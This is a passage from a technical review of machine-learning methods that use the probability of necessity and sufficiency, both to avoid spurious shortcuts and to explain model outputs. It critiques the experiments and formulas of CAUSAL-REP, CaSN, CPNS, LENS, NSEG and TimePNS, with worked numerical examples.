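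However, colour is an unusually easy shortcut for CAUSAL-REP to exclude. It changes every pixel of a digit, so a factor model can easily capture it in C, the common cause that the method keeps out of the representation. A shortcut confined to a few pixels would be harder to exclude.

Wang and Jordan also tested a version of CAUSAL-REP that needs no labels while it learns the representation. It treats each picture and its altered copies as a separate class. They compared it with contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognize altered copies of the same picture. In this test, both the colour and the position of a digit were shortcuts, but the altered copies differed only in position. Contrastive training therefore did not discourage the network from relying on colour, and its accuracy fell once the correlation passed 0.7. CAUSAL-REP's accuracy again stayed near the maximum.

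### Faces

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for attributes such as "goatee" and "black hair". Wang and Jordan chose 5,000 training pictures in which a target attribute and another attribute usually occurred together, and 5,000 test pictures in which they did not. They planted nothing in the pictures themselves. The last three columns give accuracy on the test pictures.

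| Target | Other attribute | Correlation in training | Correlation in test | CAUSAL-REP | Plain network | VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arched eyebrows | Bags under eyes | 0.78 | −0.80 | 0.539 | 0.514 | 0.499 |
| Arched eyebrows | Earrings | 0.80 | −0.79 | 0.521 | 0.504 | 0.494 |
| Attractive | Necklace | 0.79 | −0.79 | 0.537 | 0.505 | 0.485 |
| Black hair | Open mouth | 0.79 | −0.80 | 0.594 | 0.566 | 0.505 |
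| Moustache | Black hair | 0.76 | −0.78 | 0.525 | 0.512 | 0.540 |
| Goatee | Male | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.728 | 0.566 | 0.867 |
| Moustache | Male | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.787 | 0.555 | 0.855 |

CAUSAL-REP beat the plain network on all seven pairs, but on the first five its lead was only 1 to 3 percentage points, about the size of the reported spread between runs. None of the three methods did well on those five pairs. If each attribute appears in about half the pictures, guessing would score 50%, and a classifier that used only the other attribute would score about 10%. The plain network was therefore not relying only on the shortcut, and CAUSAL-REP predicted eyebrows little better than guessing would. A necklace may affect whether an annotator calls someone attractive, so some "spurious" attributes here may have a nonzero PNS.

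The gains are much larger for the two pairs that involve sex, at 16 and 23 points, but the VAE did even better on both. Wang and Jordan explain that only men have goatees or moustaches in their sample, which violates positivity, so CAUSAL-REP's bound is no longer valid. The VAE's accuracy varied widely, with a spread of 0.165 for goatees and 0.212 for moustaches.

The composition of the test set may explain some of this. If only men have goatees in the test set too, a correlation of 0.05 is possible only if goatees are rare, women are rare, or both. If goatees are rare, a model can score well by always answering "no goatee", so high accuracy alone doesn't show that it recognizes goatees. The VAE was also not trained to find causes.

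### Reviews and the accuracy given up

The text experiments used Amazon, Tripadvisor and Yelp reviews, counting four or five stars as positive and one or two as negative. Wang and Jordan inserted "as", "also", "am" and "an" at random into positive training reviews, giving the words a correlation of about 0.9 with the label. Logistic regression, which gives each word a weight and adds the weights up, ranked the inserted words as the most informative. It did well on held-out reviews that contained them and badly on reviews without them. CAUSAL-REP did about equally well on both and favoured words obviously related to the rating. The inserted words do not cause the star rating, but if they usually went into the same reviews, they also varied together, which again makes a shortcut easy for the factor model to absorb.

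Three more datasets of film and book reviews contain no inserted words. The figures show accuracy on held-out reviews from the original source and on shifted reviews.

| Dataset | Logistic regression, original | Logistic regression, shifted | CAUSAL-REP, original | CAUSAL-REP, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB-L | 0.669 | 0.591 | 0.645 | 0.642 |
| IMDB-S | 0.836 | 0.570 | 0.682 | 0.621 |
| Kindle | 0.850 | 0.468 | 0.618 | 0.572 |

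On the Kindle reviews, logistic regression lost 38 points of accuracy when the data shifted, and CAUSAL-REP lost fewer than 5. Wang and Jordan treat this stability as evidence of a non-spurious representation. But CAUSAL-REP had much less accuracy to lose. It scored 23 points lower than logistic regression on the original Kindle reviews and 10 points higher on the shifted ones. On a mixture of the two, CAUSAL-REP would be more accurate only if more than 69% of the reviews were shifted. The break-even share is 75% for IMDB-S and 32% for IMDB-L, where CAUSAL-REP was only slightly less accurate than logistic regression on the original reviews.

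Any method that ignores a predictive shortcut will lose some accuracy on the original data, and this does not count against the method as a search for causes. However, a reader can tell whether a book review is favourable without using shortcuts, so the causes of the label must be in the text. CAUSAL-REP's accuracy of 57% to 62% on Kindle reviews means that it missed most of them. Its text representations are weighted averages of word counts, so they cannot distinguish phrases that contain the same words in a different order, such as "good, not bad" and "bad, not good".

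### Words that are necessary but not sufficient

Negation complicates the idea of removing spurious features. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, point out that researchers had called two different kinds of word spurious. In "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", replacing the director's name would not change the sentiment. In other texts, the label depends on the word "not" in combination with other words.

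They define PN and PS for a feature in a given context, and they remove a feature by putting something else that fits the context in its place. Averaging over contexts gives each feature one PN and one PS. They then define spuriousness as 1 − PS, which makes almost every word spurious to some degree, and they distinguish two groups:

- Irrelevant features, such as the director's name, have a low PN and a low PS.
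- Necessary features, such as "not", have a high PN and a low PS.

So far, a spurious feature has meant one that does not cause the label, so only the irrelevant features are spurious. The word "not" causes the label in combination with other words.

Joshi and colleagues tested the distinction between necessary and irrelevant features on natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The necessary features were negation words and a large overlap between the words of the two sentences. The irrelevant feature was "!!", which they added to a quarter of the examples, chosen so that 90% of them had the label "neutral".

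To estimate PN, they masked the feature in 20 examples, used a language model to fill the gap with something different, and labelled the results themselves. The estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for overlap and 0 for "!!". Because people labelled the edited texts, these estimates measure PN for the label directly, without the assumptions that observational data require. They are also rough, since with 20 examples an estimate of 0.8 is compatible with true values from about 0.56 to 0.94.

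A common remedy for shortcuts is to balance the training data, so that each label is equally common with and without the feature. Joshi and colleagues balanced the labels, trained RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, only on examples with the feature, and tested it on examples without it. For "!!", accuracy hardly changed. For overlap, the model did badly on sentence pairs with few words in common, especially when the first sentence implied the second, although overlap did not predict the label in the training data. Pairs with high overlap often require knowledge of synonyms, such as "whole week" and "entire week", while pairs with low overlap may require knowledge of the world, such as that northern Canada is cold, which a model does not learn from balanced labels alone.

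Another remedy is to erase the feature from the model's representation by repeatedly finding the direction that best predicts the feature and removing it. After about 300 rounds, overlap had largely disappeared from the representation. Accuracy fell sharply on pairs with high overlap but no implication, and fell less on average over all pairs. Erasing "!!" had little effect on accuracy.

The same distinction helps explain the seemingly paradoxical earlier finding that balancing can make a feature easier to detect in the representation. In one synthetic task, the label depended on whether the first two symbols of a sequence matched, and the symbol 2 was irrelevant. In a second task, the presence of a 2 reversed the label. As Joshi and colleagues reduced the correlation between the 2 and the label, the 2 became harder to detect in the network's representation in the first task. In the second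 task it remained easy to detect even with no correlation, because predicting the label required it.

Their results with real text are more mixed. They measured how compactly a simple classifier could encode whether the feature was present, given the representation. A higher score means that the feature is easier to extract. Balancing reduced the score for "!!" from 47.6 to 10.2, while two methods that reweight the training examples instead gave 42.9 and 48.5. For overlap, all three methods gave scores slightly above the original 3.5. The representation still contained "!!" in every case, since the simple classifier detected it at least 97.7% of the time.

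Finding a feature in a representation is therefore not evidence that the model misuses it, and erasing every feature that correlates with the label can remove causes. Training on the lower bound of PNS can also remove causes. If matching and non-matching sequences are equally common, the 2 in the second synthetic task has a lower bound of zero, as "not" does in the short film reviews. A method that scored features one at a time would discard the 2.

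Joshi and colleagues also found that the choice of shifted data can determine whether a model appears to rely on a shortcut. They tested RoBERTa-large on pairs of sentences that share many words but in which the first does not imply the second. It got 93.6% right on pairs from its usual dataset and 56.2% on HANS, a test set designed to expose reliance on word overlap. BERT-base, a smaller model, got 82.5% and 12.9%. Many HANS sentences use constructions that are rare in the training data, such as the passive voice, and a model that has not learned these will fail whether or not it relies on overlap. A large fall in accuracy on shifted data can therefore overstate reliance on a shortcut.

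### A risk function for unseen domains

CAUSAL-REP works with a single dataset. Most later methods follow CaSN (Yang and colleagues, 2023), which learns from several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and paintings, and is meant to perform well on a new one. Yang and colleagues argue that a feature can be stable across domains and still predict the label poorly. For example, cats have pointy ears in every domain, but pointy ears aren't enough to identify a cat because foxes have them too.

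For each input, CaSN infers features c and draws a replacement c̄ that must differ from c by at least a fixed distance. Let a be the probability that the classifier gives the wrong label from c, and b the probability that it still gives the recorded label from c̄. The PNS risk is the average of a + b. Training adjusts the features to reduce the risk under the replacement that makes it highest.

The risk is valid only under monotonicity, the assumption that there are no reversers, so Yang and colleagues rewrite it to include what they call a monotonicity measurement. With two labels, the outputs from c and c̄ agree with probability:

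M = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) = a + b − 2ab

So a + b = M + 2ab, which is at most M + 2a, and CaSN minimizes a version of that upper bound. The CaSN paper states the equality for averages over the whole dataset, where it generally fails, but the inequality still holds. M is the share of cases in which the replacement leaves the output unchanged, so it does not measure monotonicity, despite its name. If c always gave the wrong label and c̄ always gave the right one, every case would be a reverser, yet M would be zero. Only the term 2a penalizes reversers.

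Pearl's identity, which combines PN and PS into PNS, also causes difficulty when applied to features with more than two values, because it assumes that every case has either the feature or a single alternative. When Yang and colleagues apply it to an eye-size feature with three values, they get a PS of 3, although a probability cannot exceed 1. The risk function does not use the identity, but it follows that a low risk cannot be read as a PNS in Pearl's sense.

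Their main theorem bounds the risk in an unseen domain:

risk in the new domain ≤ β · (M + 2a in the training domains) + η

Here β is the largest factor by which any kind of labelled input is more common in the new domain than in training. The term η covers inputs that never occur in training. Neither is known in advance, so CaSN cannot minimize them.

The bound also gives no reason to prefer causes. In a standard version of the coloured digits, colour matches the label in 90% and 80% of pictures in the two training domains, but in only 10% in a new domain. A classifier that uses only colour is therefore wrong 15% of the time on average in training and 90% of the time in the new domain, and this rise in mismatches makes β 6. The dataset's designers also flipped a quarter of the labels, so a classifier that uses only the digit's shape is wrong 25% of the time in every domain. With M at zero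 for both, the bound is 6 × 0.5 = 3 for shape and 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 for colour. Since β is the same for every classifier, minimizing the bound means choosing the one that does best in training, which here is the colour classifier.

As expected, when the colour was reversed, CaSN reached 10.3% accuracy and ordinary training 10.0%, which is what a classifier that relied on colour would get. CAUSAL-REP had succeeded with coloured digits, but that experiment used different digits and a single training set, so the two results can't be used to rank the methods.

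Yang and colleagues also ran CaSN on two standard image collections, PACS and VLCS, each with four domains. They trained on three domains and tested on the fourth, repeating this until each domain had been the test set. One variant of CaSN adds a penalty called IRM, which favours features for which the same classifier works best in every domain. Another uses a penalty called MMD, which favours features with the same distribution in every domain.

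| Accuracy (%) | PACS, average | PACS, worst domain | VLCS, average | VLCS, worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.5 | 79.3 | 77.5 | 64.3 |
| CaSN | 86.0 | 80.2 | 77.2 | 64.8 |
| CaSN with IRM penalty | 83.5 | 77.9 | 78.2 | 65.7 |
| CaSN with MMD penalty | 85.5 | 80.2 | 78.1 | 65.9 |

The published table lists the last variant's worst PACS result as 81.4, its accuracy on cartoons, but its accuracy on sketches was lower, at 80.2. The largest gains in average accuracy are 0.5 points on PACS and 0.7 on VLCS, from different variants. With two runs per setting and standard errors that often exceed half a point, these gains are hard to distinguish from chance.

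On SpuCoAnimals, a collection of pictures in which birds and dogs usually appear against particular backgrounds, ordinary training scored 8.3% on the worst combination of animal and background, and CaSN scored 9.7%. Labeling each picture with its combination, so that training could balance them, raised the score to 41.1%. Adding CaSN to that raised it to 42.0%. The PNS risk therefore added about 1 point in each case, compared with about 33 points from the labels.

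Their synthetic data test more directly what CaSN learns. The label copies one binary cause with 15% of values flipped, and the inputs also contain a "sufficient" feature, a "necessary" feature and a spurious one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the representation's correlation was 0.90 with the cause, 0.65 with the sufficient feature, 0.67 with the necessary one and 0.13 with the spurious one. The last figure rose to 0.37 when the data had a stronger spurious correlation. The generator computes the label from the cause alone, and the sufficient and necessary features are imperfect copies of that cause. Changing either of them while the cause stays fixed would leave the label unchanged, so they too are spurious in the sense used here, and the useful result is the 0.90 correlation with the cause.

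### Molecules and text

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) presented the graph version in *Unifying Invariance and Spuriousity for Graph Out-of-Distribution via Probability of Necessity*. A molecule is a graph whose nodes are atoms, and the task is to find the part of it that determines a property. In their example, the chemical groups –COOH and –OH determine two classes. A method designed mainly for training accuracy may include a benzene ring that happens to be present in the training data. If the method is designed mainly for stability, it may keep only –OH, which both groups contain, and then it cannot tell the classes apart.

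Their method trains one network to extract a sufficient part and another to extract a necessary part, then averages the predictions from the two. It adapts CaSN's risk and minimizes an upper bound on that risk. The bound covers any two training environments and uses a measure of the distance between graphs. Chen and colleagues report higher accuracy than earlier methods on several simulated and real benchmarks. But they also train a classifier on the spurious parts and include it in the final prediction, because spurious parts can help when labels are noisy. Their model's higher accuracy on shifted data is therefore not evidence that it relies only on causes.

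In *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, Zhou and Zhu (2024) apply PNS to the last layer of BERT, a language model. They first train the model with a penalty that discourages correlation between the features in that layer, then retrain only the last layer. During retraining, they set each feature to zero in turn, compare the model's probability for the recorded label with and without the feature, and calculate a lower bound on the feature's PNS. The loss falls as the product of these bounds rises. Because the probabilities come from the model, this is PNS for the model's output, although the aim is to find features that cause the label.

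Zhou and Zhu print the bound incorrectly. They subtract the probability that the outcome does not occur without the feature, whereas Tian and Pearl subtract the probability that it does. If the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.9 with or without a useless feature, the correct bound is 0, but the printed formula gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. For a decisive feature, whose removal lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, the correct bound is 0.8, but the printed formula gives 0. If the program follows the formula, it gives higher scores to features whose removal makes less difference.

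Zhou and Zhu tested the method on online comments, sentence pairs, and restaurant and beer reviews with planted shortcuts. On most of the four tasks, they report better results than other methods that do not require the shortcut to be specified, and in some cases better results than methods that do. Their method also gives more weight to training examples that the first model got wrong, which is an established way to reduce reliance on shortcuts, so its overall success cannot be attributed to the PNS term alone.

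### Learning classes in stages

The most recent of these methods addresses a different kind of shift, class-incremental learning, in which a model learns a few classes at a time and must still recognize the earlier ones. One approach freezes the network that learned the old classes and adds a new network for each batch. Zhang, Chu and Li (2026), in *Causally Sufficient and Necessary Feature Expansion for Class-Incremental Learning*, argue that each network tends to learn the easiest cue, and that these cues then collide. For example, a model that separates wolves from cats by their ears will have trouble when dogs are added.

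CPNS concerns the model's output: it is the probability that the model classifies a picture correctly from its actual features and incorrectly from a replacement. The program generates the replacement by moving the features a short distance towards the nearest competing class. It does this once among the new classes and once between the new and old classes, and training rewards a high score in both.

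Because the program can run the classifier on both versions, it can count reversers, which here are pictures that the model gets wrong with the actual features and right with the replacement. The share of reversers equals the gap between PNS and the difference in accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues prove that it is at most half the risk. In one experiment, this share averaged 2.3% for replacements among the new classes and 4.5% for replacements between new and old classes. These figures measure monotonicity better than CaSN's M does, although the same runs could also have been used to compute PNS directly.

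They also bound how far PNS can fall below 1 on new pictures, using the training loss and a term that shrinks as the sample grows. The guarantee holds only for pictures from the same distribution as the training data, so it does not cover shifted data. A high CPNS also does not identify what the features are. The replacement is a direction in the network's feature space that changes the answer, and it may correspond to a bird's plumage or to the water behind it.

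To test that possibility, Zhang and colleagues planted a shortcut. They cut birds of 200 species out of their photographs and pasted 90% of each species' training pictures onto one type of background (forest, grassland or water). At test time, they placed each unaltered bird on all three types. The table shows accuracy after the last batch of classes. DER and BitFea add networks, while CPrompt adapts a large network already trained on other pictures.

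| Method | Usual background (%) | Other backgrounds (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DER | 57.50 | 48.63 | 8.87 |
| DER with CPNS | 59.22 | 53.49 | 5.73 |
| BitFea | 58.41 | 51.54 | 6.87 |
| BitFea with CPNS | 60.12 | 55.52 | 4.60 |
| CPrompt | 81.92 | 78.93 | 2.99 |
| CPrompt with CPNS | 82.80 | 81.17 | 1.63 |

This is the strongest of the experiments on trained models, because the bird's pixels are identical in both columns and only the background can account for the drop. CPNS reduced the drop for all six methods Zhang and colleagues tried, although about two-thirds of it remained for DER and BitFea. CPNS also raised accuracy on the usual backgrounds, whereas CAUSAL-REP lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews. The drop understates how often the background affects the output, because some predictions become correct on a new background and offset others that become wrong.

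On standard collections without planted backgrounds, CPNS raised the final accuracy of methods that add networks by 0.65 to 2.42 points. On collections of similar-looking birds, flowers and foods, the gains averaged 2.56 points. Training took about a quarter longer with CPNS. The gains depended on the training schedule. With DER on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, average accuracy over all stages was 75.36% without CPNS. Applying both parts of CPNS from the start reduced it to 75.16%, while introducing the comparison with old classes halfway through training raised it to 77.08%.

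Zhang and colleagues also compared CPNS with CaSN and with C³, a 2024 PNS-based method for multimodal data, which combine several kinds of input such as pictures and text. They adapted each to DER and measured accuracy after the last batch of classes.

| Method | CIFAR-100 (%) | Bird species (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DER | 64.35 | 52.88 |
| DER with CaSN | 65.12 | 53.59 |
| DER with C³ | 65.23 | 53.22 |
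| DER with CPNS | 66.53 | 56.86 |

CaSN and C³ each added less than a point, in line with CaSN's modest results on PACS and VLCS. The comparison favours CPNS because it is the only one of the three designed for learning in stages. In the background test, prior training made a larger difference than any of the PNS terms. CPrompt without CPNS lost 2.99 points when the backgrounds changed, which was less than any of the methods that add networks lost with CPNS.

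## Interventions on a model's inputs

A fall in accuracy on shifted data is only indirect evidence that a model relies on a feature. Anyone who can run the model can test this directly by changing the feature in one input and running the model again. These tests measure the effect on the model's output, so a high probability of necessity and sufficiency doesn't show what causes the label.

### Two tests and a worked example

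Most methods combine two tests, which both start from an input that has the feature and gets some output y. In the removal test, the tester changes only the feature. In the keep test, the tester keeps only the feature and changes everything else. The scores are:

- necessity = P(output is not y | the feature is replaced and the rest stays the same)
- sufficiency = P(output is y | the feature stays the same and the rest is replaced)

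Suppose a shop's classifier sorts emails into "complaint" and "other", and it returns "complaint" for "The kettle broke, please send a refund". To measure how much the word "refund" matters, a tester replaces it with ten other nouns, such as "catalogue", "plumber" and "receipt". The output changes in six of the reruns, so necessity is 0.6. She then puts "refund" in place of a noun in ten other emails, and the classifier returns "complaint" for eight of them, so sufficiency is 0.8. Ten reruns give only a rough estimate of each score. These results are compatible with a true necessity from about 0.26 to 0.88 and a true sufficiency from about 0.44 to 0.97.

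The removal test estimates Pearl's probability of necessity (PN) for this email, because the email already contains the word and is classified as a complaint. The keep test differs from Pearl's probability of sufficiency (PS), which counts only cases that lack both the feature and the outcome. Suppose that the classifier had marked five of the ten other emails as complaints before they received the word. Those five provide little evidence about the effect of "refund", because the classifier would have returned "complaint" for them anyway. Of the five that it had marked "other", three became complaints, so PS is 3/5, or 0.6.

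In *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) apply nearly this version of the test to classifiers that assess drilling sites for oil and gas. They take a feature's value from a reference case and insert it into real cases that got the opposite output. The sufficiency score is the fraction of those cases that switch to the reference case's output. To measure necessity, they vary one feature and count how many outputs change, as in the email example.

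### Searching for a change

Mothilal and Tan (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, use a search program in place of random changes. The program receives an input and looks for similar inputs that get a different output, which researchers in this field call counterfactual examples. Mothilal and Tan ask it for a fixed number of distinct examples per input and restrict which features it may change:

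- necessity = share of the requested examples that it finds by changing only the feature
- sufficiency = share that it finds when it may change everything − share that it finds when the feature must stay the same

They used these scores to check the rankings of LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a linear model to the outputs for random variations of an input and ranks features by their coefficients. SHAP averages how much a feature adds to the prediction over all combinations of the other features. They tested 200 inputs from each of three datasets about incomes and loans, and requested between one and eight examples per input.

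On German Credit, which has 20 features, none of the three top-ranked features had a necessity above 50%, and necessity was often below 30%. Changing the features outside the top three almost always produced the requested examples. LendingClub was the exception, where the lender's own loan grade dominates. LIME ranked the grade first for 98% of the inputs, and changing LIME's top feature was nearly always enough when the program had to find only one example. Sufficiency was close to zero for the top features on the other two datasets and below 20% even for the loan grade.

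A feature with a small weight can still change a model's output. Mothilal and Tan consider a model that returns 1 when 0.45 · x1 + 0.1 · x2 is at least 0.5, and an input where both features equal 1. LIME and SHAP give x1 much more credit because its weight is larger, but lowering x2 to 0.49 also changes the output. If we instead replace one feature at a time with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the output changes 89% of the time for x1 and 50% of the time for x2. LIME and SHAP therefore rank the features correctly, but the ratio between these percentages is much smaller than the ratio between the weights.

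Some of the low necessity scores come from the way Mothilal and Tan count. A yes-or-no feature has only one other value, so changing it alone can supply at most one distinct example. If the program has to find eight, necessity cannot exceed 12.5%, however strongly the output depends on the feature. The loan grade has seven levels, so its limit is 75%. The German Credit comparison is also between one feature and 17. Mothilal and Tan also changed the top three features together, which raised necessity, but not to 100% when they requested more than one example.

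The sufficiency scores are stricter than they look because a search program looks for exceptions. If a feature preserves the output in 99 of 100 random surroundings and the program finds the hundredth, the feature's sufficiency is zero. "Refund" would also score zero, although it got 0.8 in the keep test. A poor search can raise the scores. One of the two search programs often failed to find several distinct examples for LendingClub, which gave higher sufficiency scores to the features it had to leave unchanged. I would therefore take a score near zero to mean only that the feature does not guarantee the output, since it may still contribute substantially.

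Mothilal and Tan's last dataset, from a hospital emergency department, has 222 features. Changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many examples as changing its first or second. For about a quarter of the patients, the third feature was the severity level a triage nurse had assigned. LIME's and SHAP's scores were almost uncorrelated on these data, so at least one of them must be a poor guide to what would change the output.

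### The smallest sufficient sets

Scoring one feature at a time misses conjunctions, as with the spam filter that needs both a link and a request for money. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, search for sets of features. Their method, LENS, needs a model, a distribution of altered inputs, a list of candidate conditions (which they call factors) and an order of preference among these, such as "fewer features first". It then proceeds as follows:

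1. Draw a sample of altered inputs and run the model on them.
2. Take the factors in order of preference.
3. Skip any factor that only adds conditions to one already accepted.
4. Accept a factor if the output occurs in at least a chosen share of the altered inputs that satisfy it, for example 90%.
5. Report what share of all the altered inputs with that output satisfy at least one accepted factor or an extension of one.

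Step 4 uses Watson and colleagues' sufficiency score, P(output is y | factor holds), and step 5 uses their necessity score, P(factor holds | output is y). In classifier terms, these are precision and recall, and recall is quite different from Pearl's PN. A factor can have a recall of 1 because nearly every altered input satisfies it, even if removing it would change nothing. Watson and colleagues recognize this and show that their framework can recover Pearl's PN as the sufficiency of the factor's absence for the opposite output, provided that the altered inputs come from the right counterfactual distribution.

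They also prove that a feature's Shapley value, which SHAP is based on, is the average amount by which adding the feature to a set of other features raises the set's sufficiency. This may help explain why the features SHAP ranked highest often failed Mothilal and Tan's necessity test.

LENS met a 90% threshold on all 100 inputs it explained from German Credit, while Anchors, an earlier method that searches for similar rules, missed it on 14. Sets found by LENS also had higher sufficiency than SHAP's top features at every size from one to nine, but this comparison favors LENS because it selects sets for sufficiency and SHAP does not. The drawback of LENS is that it checks every possible set. Watson and colleagues reduced each email in one experiment to ten parts, such as the sender and the subject line, which gives 1,023 sets, and twenty parts would give more than a million.

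### What takes the removed feature's place

The main difficulty with all these tests is choosing what to replace an input with, as Watson and colleagues' examples from film reviews show. Their classifier wrongly returned "positive" for "read book forget movie". The usual way to remove a word is to replace it with a standard placeholder for unknown words, but this classifier also returned "positive" for the placeholder, so Watson and colleagues used the word "plate" instead. Replacing any one of "read", "forget" and "movie" with "plate" made the output negative, and keeping those three words was enough to preserve the original output. If they had used the placeholder, they might have concluded that some of these words did not matter.

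In their other example, the classifier correctly returned "negative" for "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched". Keeping "choose" and replacing every other word with the placeholder preserved the output. Replacing only "better" changed it. So "choose" was sufficient for the output when all the other words were placeholders, but not when most of them were the review's own words. People don't write strings of placeholders with one real word, so it is unclear why a classifier's output on them matters.

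The kettle email has the same problem as the swear words in online comments. If the tester deletes "refund", the email ends with "please send a", and the classifier may react to the broken sentence. If she substitutes "replacement" or "apology", most of the altered emails will still be complaints. Each replacement can give a different score, so a necessity score is incomplete without a description of the replacements.

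Several methods make the altered inputs more realistic. Watson and colleagues take replacement values from real data in most of their experiments, and suggest generative models where real data are sparse or biased. They warn that errors in such a model would become errors in the explanation. Chowdhury and colleagues insert the feature into real cases with the opposite output, partly to avoid producing outliers. But a combination of realistic values can still be impossible, for example when one person's age is paired with another's employment record.

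A single replacement value can also hide a feature's influence. Suppose a model returns 1 when x1 − x2 is greater than 1, and ignores x3. The input is (1, 1, 1), and the tester removes features by setting them to 0. No combination of removals makes the difference exceed 1, so x1 appears as irrelevant as x3. *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with a method called FANS, which also examines real inputs near the one being explained. FANS gives more weight to inputs that are closer and that respond to a first perturbation in the required way. It then applies a different perturbation to this sample and counts how often the output changes.

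On Citeseer, a network of scientific papers, removing the features that FANS selected changed 76% of the predictions, compared with 52% for the next best method. FANS solves only part of the problem because, although it starts from real inputs, its second perturbation still sets about half of the chosen features to a fixed baseline value.

### Parts of a graph

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, look for the part of a graph that determines a network's output. In a molecule, this could be a group of atoms and the bonds between them. Their method, NSEG, maximizes a lower bound on the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS):

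PNS ≥ max[0, P(output is y | keep the part) + P(output is not y | alter the part) − 1]

This is another form of Tian and Pearl's lower bound. "Alter" can mean changing the connections, the properties of the nodes, or both, and NSEG gives each of these three cases a weight of one third.

In one example, the network gives a probability of 0.93 that a molecule is mutagenic when it receives only the selected part. Three altered versions, one of each kind, give 0.44, 0.41 and 0.38. Their average is 0.41, so the bound from these three is 0.93 − 0.41 = 0.52. But if we count predicted classes instead of probabilities, the estimated PNS is 1, because the network predicts "mutagenic" for the selected part and "not mutagenic" for all three altered versions. A tester can observe both outcomes by rerunning the network, so the bound is not needed to measure PNS. It is useful for choosing the part, because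 it changes smoothly when the selected part changes a little, and a program can therefore improve the selection step by step.

NSEG gives every connection a mask value between 0 and 1, where 0 deletes the connection and 1 keeps it. It does the same for nodes if the user wants them in the explanation. It then adjusts these values to raise the bound, with penalties for keeping too much and for values far from both 0 and 1. Cai and colleagues applied both tests to the resulting explanations. The table gives the figures for explanations that contain only connections, with each mask value rounded to 0 or 1. A good explanation has a high figure in the removal column and a low one in the last column.

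| Dataset | Output changes when the part is removed (%) | Output changes when only the part is kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes (synthetic) | 77.4 | 0.9 |
| Tree-Cycles (synthetic) | 24.8 | 5.8 |
| Tree-Grid (synthetic) | 99.1 | 0.0 |
| Mutagenicity (molecules) | 97.9 | 0.8 |
| MSRC-21 (scenes) | 96.0 | 33.1 |

The Tree-Cycles result illustrates the replacement problem. NSEG's combined score on that dataset was a perfect 100 before rounding the masks and 39.3 after. Unrounded masks produce graphs with fractional connections, which were absent from the network's training data. Removing node features creates a similar problem, because Cai and colleagues set them to zero, which leaves an atom that belongs to no element.

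On the synthetic graphs, they also compared the explanations with the shapes that determine each node's label, and NSEG identified between 75% and 89% of the correct connections. This is evidence about what causes the output only if the network learned to use those shapes. They chose not to make this comparison for molecules. Chemists often cite nitro and amino groups as the reason a compound is mutagenic, but only 76% of compounds with an aromatic nitro group and 53% of those with an aromatic amino group are mutagenic.

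### Time series

Masking works especially badly for recordings such as heart traces, because neighbouring values depend on each other and several channels often show the same event. In *Beyond Sufficiency*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue that most explanation methods for time series only check whether the selected segments preserve the output. They describe a classifier that detects heart attacks from a trace in which one segment rises and a related segment in other channels falls. Keeping either segment alone preserves the diagnosis, but only removing the rise changes it.

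The diagnosis stays the same when the tester removes everything except the fall, but it changes when the tester removes only the rise. Both runs keep the fall and remove the rise, and they differ only in the rest of the trace, which is artificial in the first run and real in the second. So either the rest of the real trace counts against a heart attack, or the artificial values count in favour of one. The words "choose" and "better" were related in the same way in the film review.

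Their method, TimePNS, selects segments with a mask and defines three scores:

- PS = P(keeping only the segments preserves the output | removing them changes it)
- PN = P(removing the segments changes the output | keeping only them preserves it)
- PNS = P(keeping only the segments preserves the output and removing them changes it)

Pearl conditions PN and PS on what happened in the observed case, whereas TimePNS conditions each score on the result of the other experiment. To see the difference, suppose a tester runs both experiments on 100 recordings.

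| | Removal changes the output | Removal does not change it |
|---|---|---|
| Segments alone preserve the output | 45 | 15 |
| Segments alone do not preserve it | 10 | 30 |

All 100 recordings contain their selected segments and have their original outputs, so Pearl's PN covers all of them and is 55/100, or 0.55. TimePNS's PN covers only the 60 recordings in the first row and is 45/60, or 0.75. Pearl's PS is undefined because no recording in the set lacks both the segments and the output. TimePNS's PS is 45/55, or 0.82. TimePNS's PNS is 0.45, which equals its PN times the 60% of recordings that passed the keep test. Pearl's identity, which gives PNS as a weighted sum of PN and PS, no longer applies.

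TimePNS's PN can be high for a bad explanation. If the segments preserved the output in only 5 of the 100 recordings, and removing them changed those 5, PN would be 1, so a reader also needs to know how many recordings passed the first test. Cai and colleagues keep Pearl's conditions in their definitions of PN and PS, but they optimize unconditional rates because a deterministic network may never produce the cases that those conditions require. FANS conditions on experiments, as TimePNS does, but swaps the names because it treats the perturbation as the cause and the changed output as the effect. Under its definitions, 0.75 would be a probability of sufficiency and 0.82 a probability of necessity.

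Ma and colleagues consider PNS too expensive to optimize directly, so TimePNS trains in two stages. In the first, a network learns a mask that preserves the classifier's output while selecting few points and avoiding isolated ones. Alongside it, an encoder learns to describe each recording by a small number of hidden factors that influence one another over time, and a decoder learns to turn these factors back into a recording. The second stage uses the factors to estimate necessity:

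1. Set one factor at one moment to a reference value.
2. Work out how this would change the other factors and all later values, using a linear approximation and keeping the random background terms fixed.
3. Decode the changed factors into a recording and run the classifier on it.
4. Record how far the probability of the original class falls.
5. Train a filter to favour the moments with the largest falls, and use it to correct the mask.

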